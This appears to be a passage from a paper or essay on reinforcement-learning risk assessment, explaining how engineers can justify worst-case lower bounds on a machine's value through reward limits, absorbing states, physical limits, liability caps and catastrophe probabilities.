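In reinforcement learning, the easiest lower bound to obtain is on the reward signal. If the software never issues a reward below r_min, no policy can have a value below r_min/(1 − γ). An engineer can justify this bound by inspecting the code. However, it applies to the number the planner receives and may have little to do with the harm that number represents.

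Suppose the machine's accident costs 100,000 but the software cuts off any penalty at 1,000. A planner that knows the exact accident probability will value the machine at about 89 and run it, although its true value is −881. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. If its rewards have a fixed range, they don't distinguish a loss at the limit from a much larger one. They note that researchers have limited rewards in Atari games in the same way, which can be harmless when the reward is only a training aid. An engineer who treats a limit on the reward as a limit on harm needs separate evidence that no real outcome is worse than the lowest reward implies.

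An absorbing state can also supply a worst value, but that value depends on the discount factor. If a failed system loses at most 100 on every later step, the state's value is at least −10,000 with γ = 0.99 and at least −100,000 with γ = 0.999, for the same accident. The engineer therefore has to defend the discount factor as well as the loss per step. The engineer could justify it by a real chance that the job ends at each step, but not by a wish to make the calculation converge. The engineer also needs evidence that failure leads to nothing worse than the assumed state. This may be true of a broken machine that stands idle but not of one that leaks a toxic chemical.

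Physical limits apply to the harm itself. A tank cannot spill more than it holds, and a slow, light robot can carry only so much energy into a collision. Evidence for such a limit would be an inventory of the people and property within reach and an analysis showing that the damage cannot spread. Weitzman has this kind of prior knowledge in mind when a risk affects only a small part of what a society owns. The calculation can still be wrong, as it was for the Castle Bravo test. A limit for one machine also does not hold for a thousand machines that might fail together.

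If a contract caps an operator's liability at 50,000 and an accident does damage worth 1,000,000, the operator loses at most 50,000 and other people bear the remaining 950,000. To use the 50,000 figure, the operator needs evidence that the contract is enforceable in such a case and that any insurer could pay. Even then, the figure is suitable only for the operator's private accounts, and anyone making a decision that covers everyone's losses has to use the full damage.

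If none of these limits is available, an engineer can still cap the probability of catastrophe, which requires no worst value. If some limit exists, a rough one may be enough. For example, suppose the probability of leaving the covered outcomes is at most 2% and the average value inside them is 99. The lower bound on the machine's value is then above zero if the engineer has evidence that no run is worth less than about −4,850. For a machine alone in a shed, an inventory showing that everything an accident could destroy is worth 3,000 would be enough.
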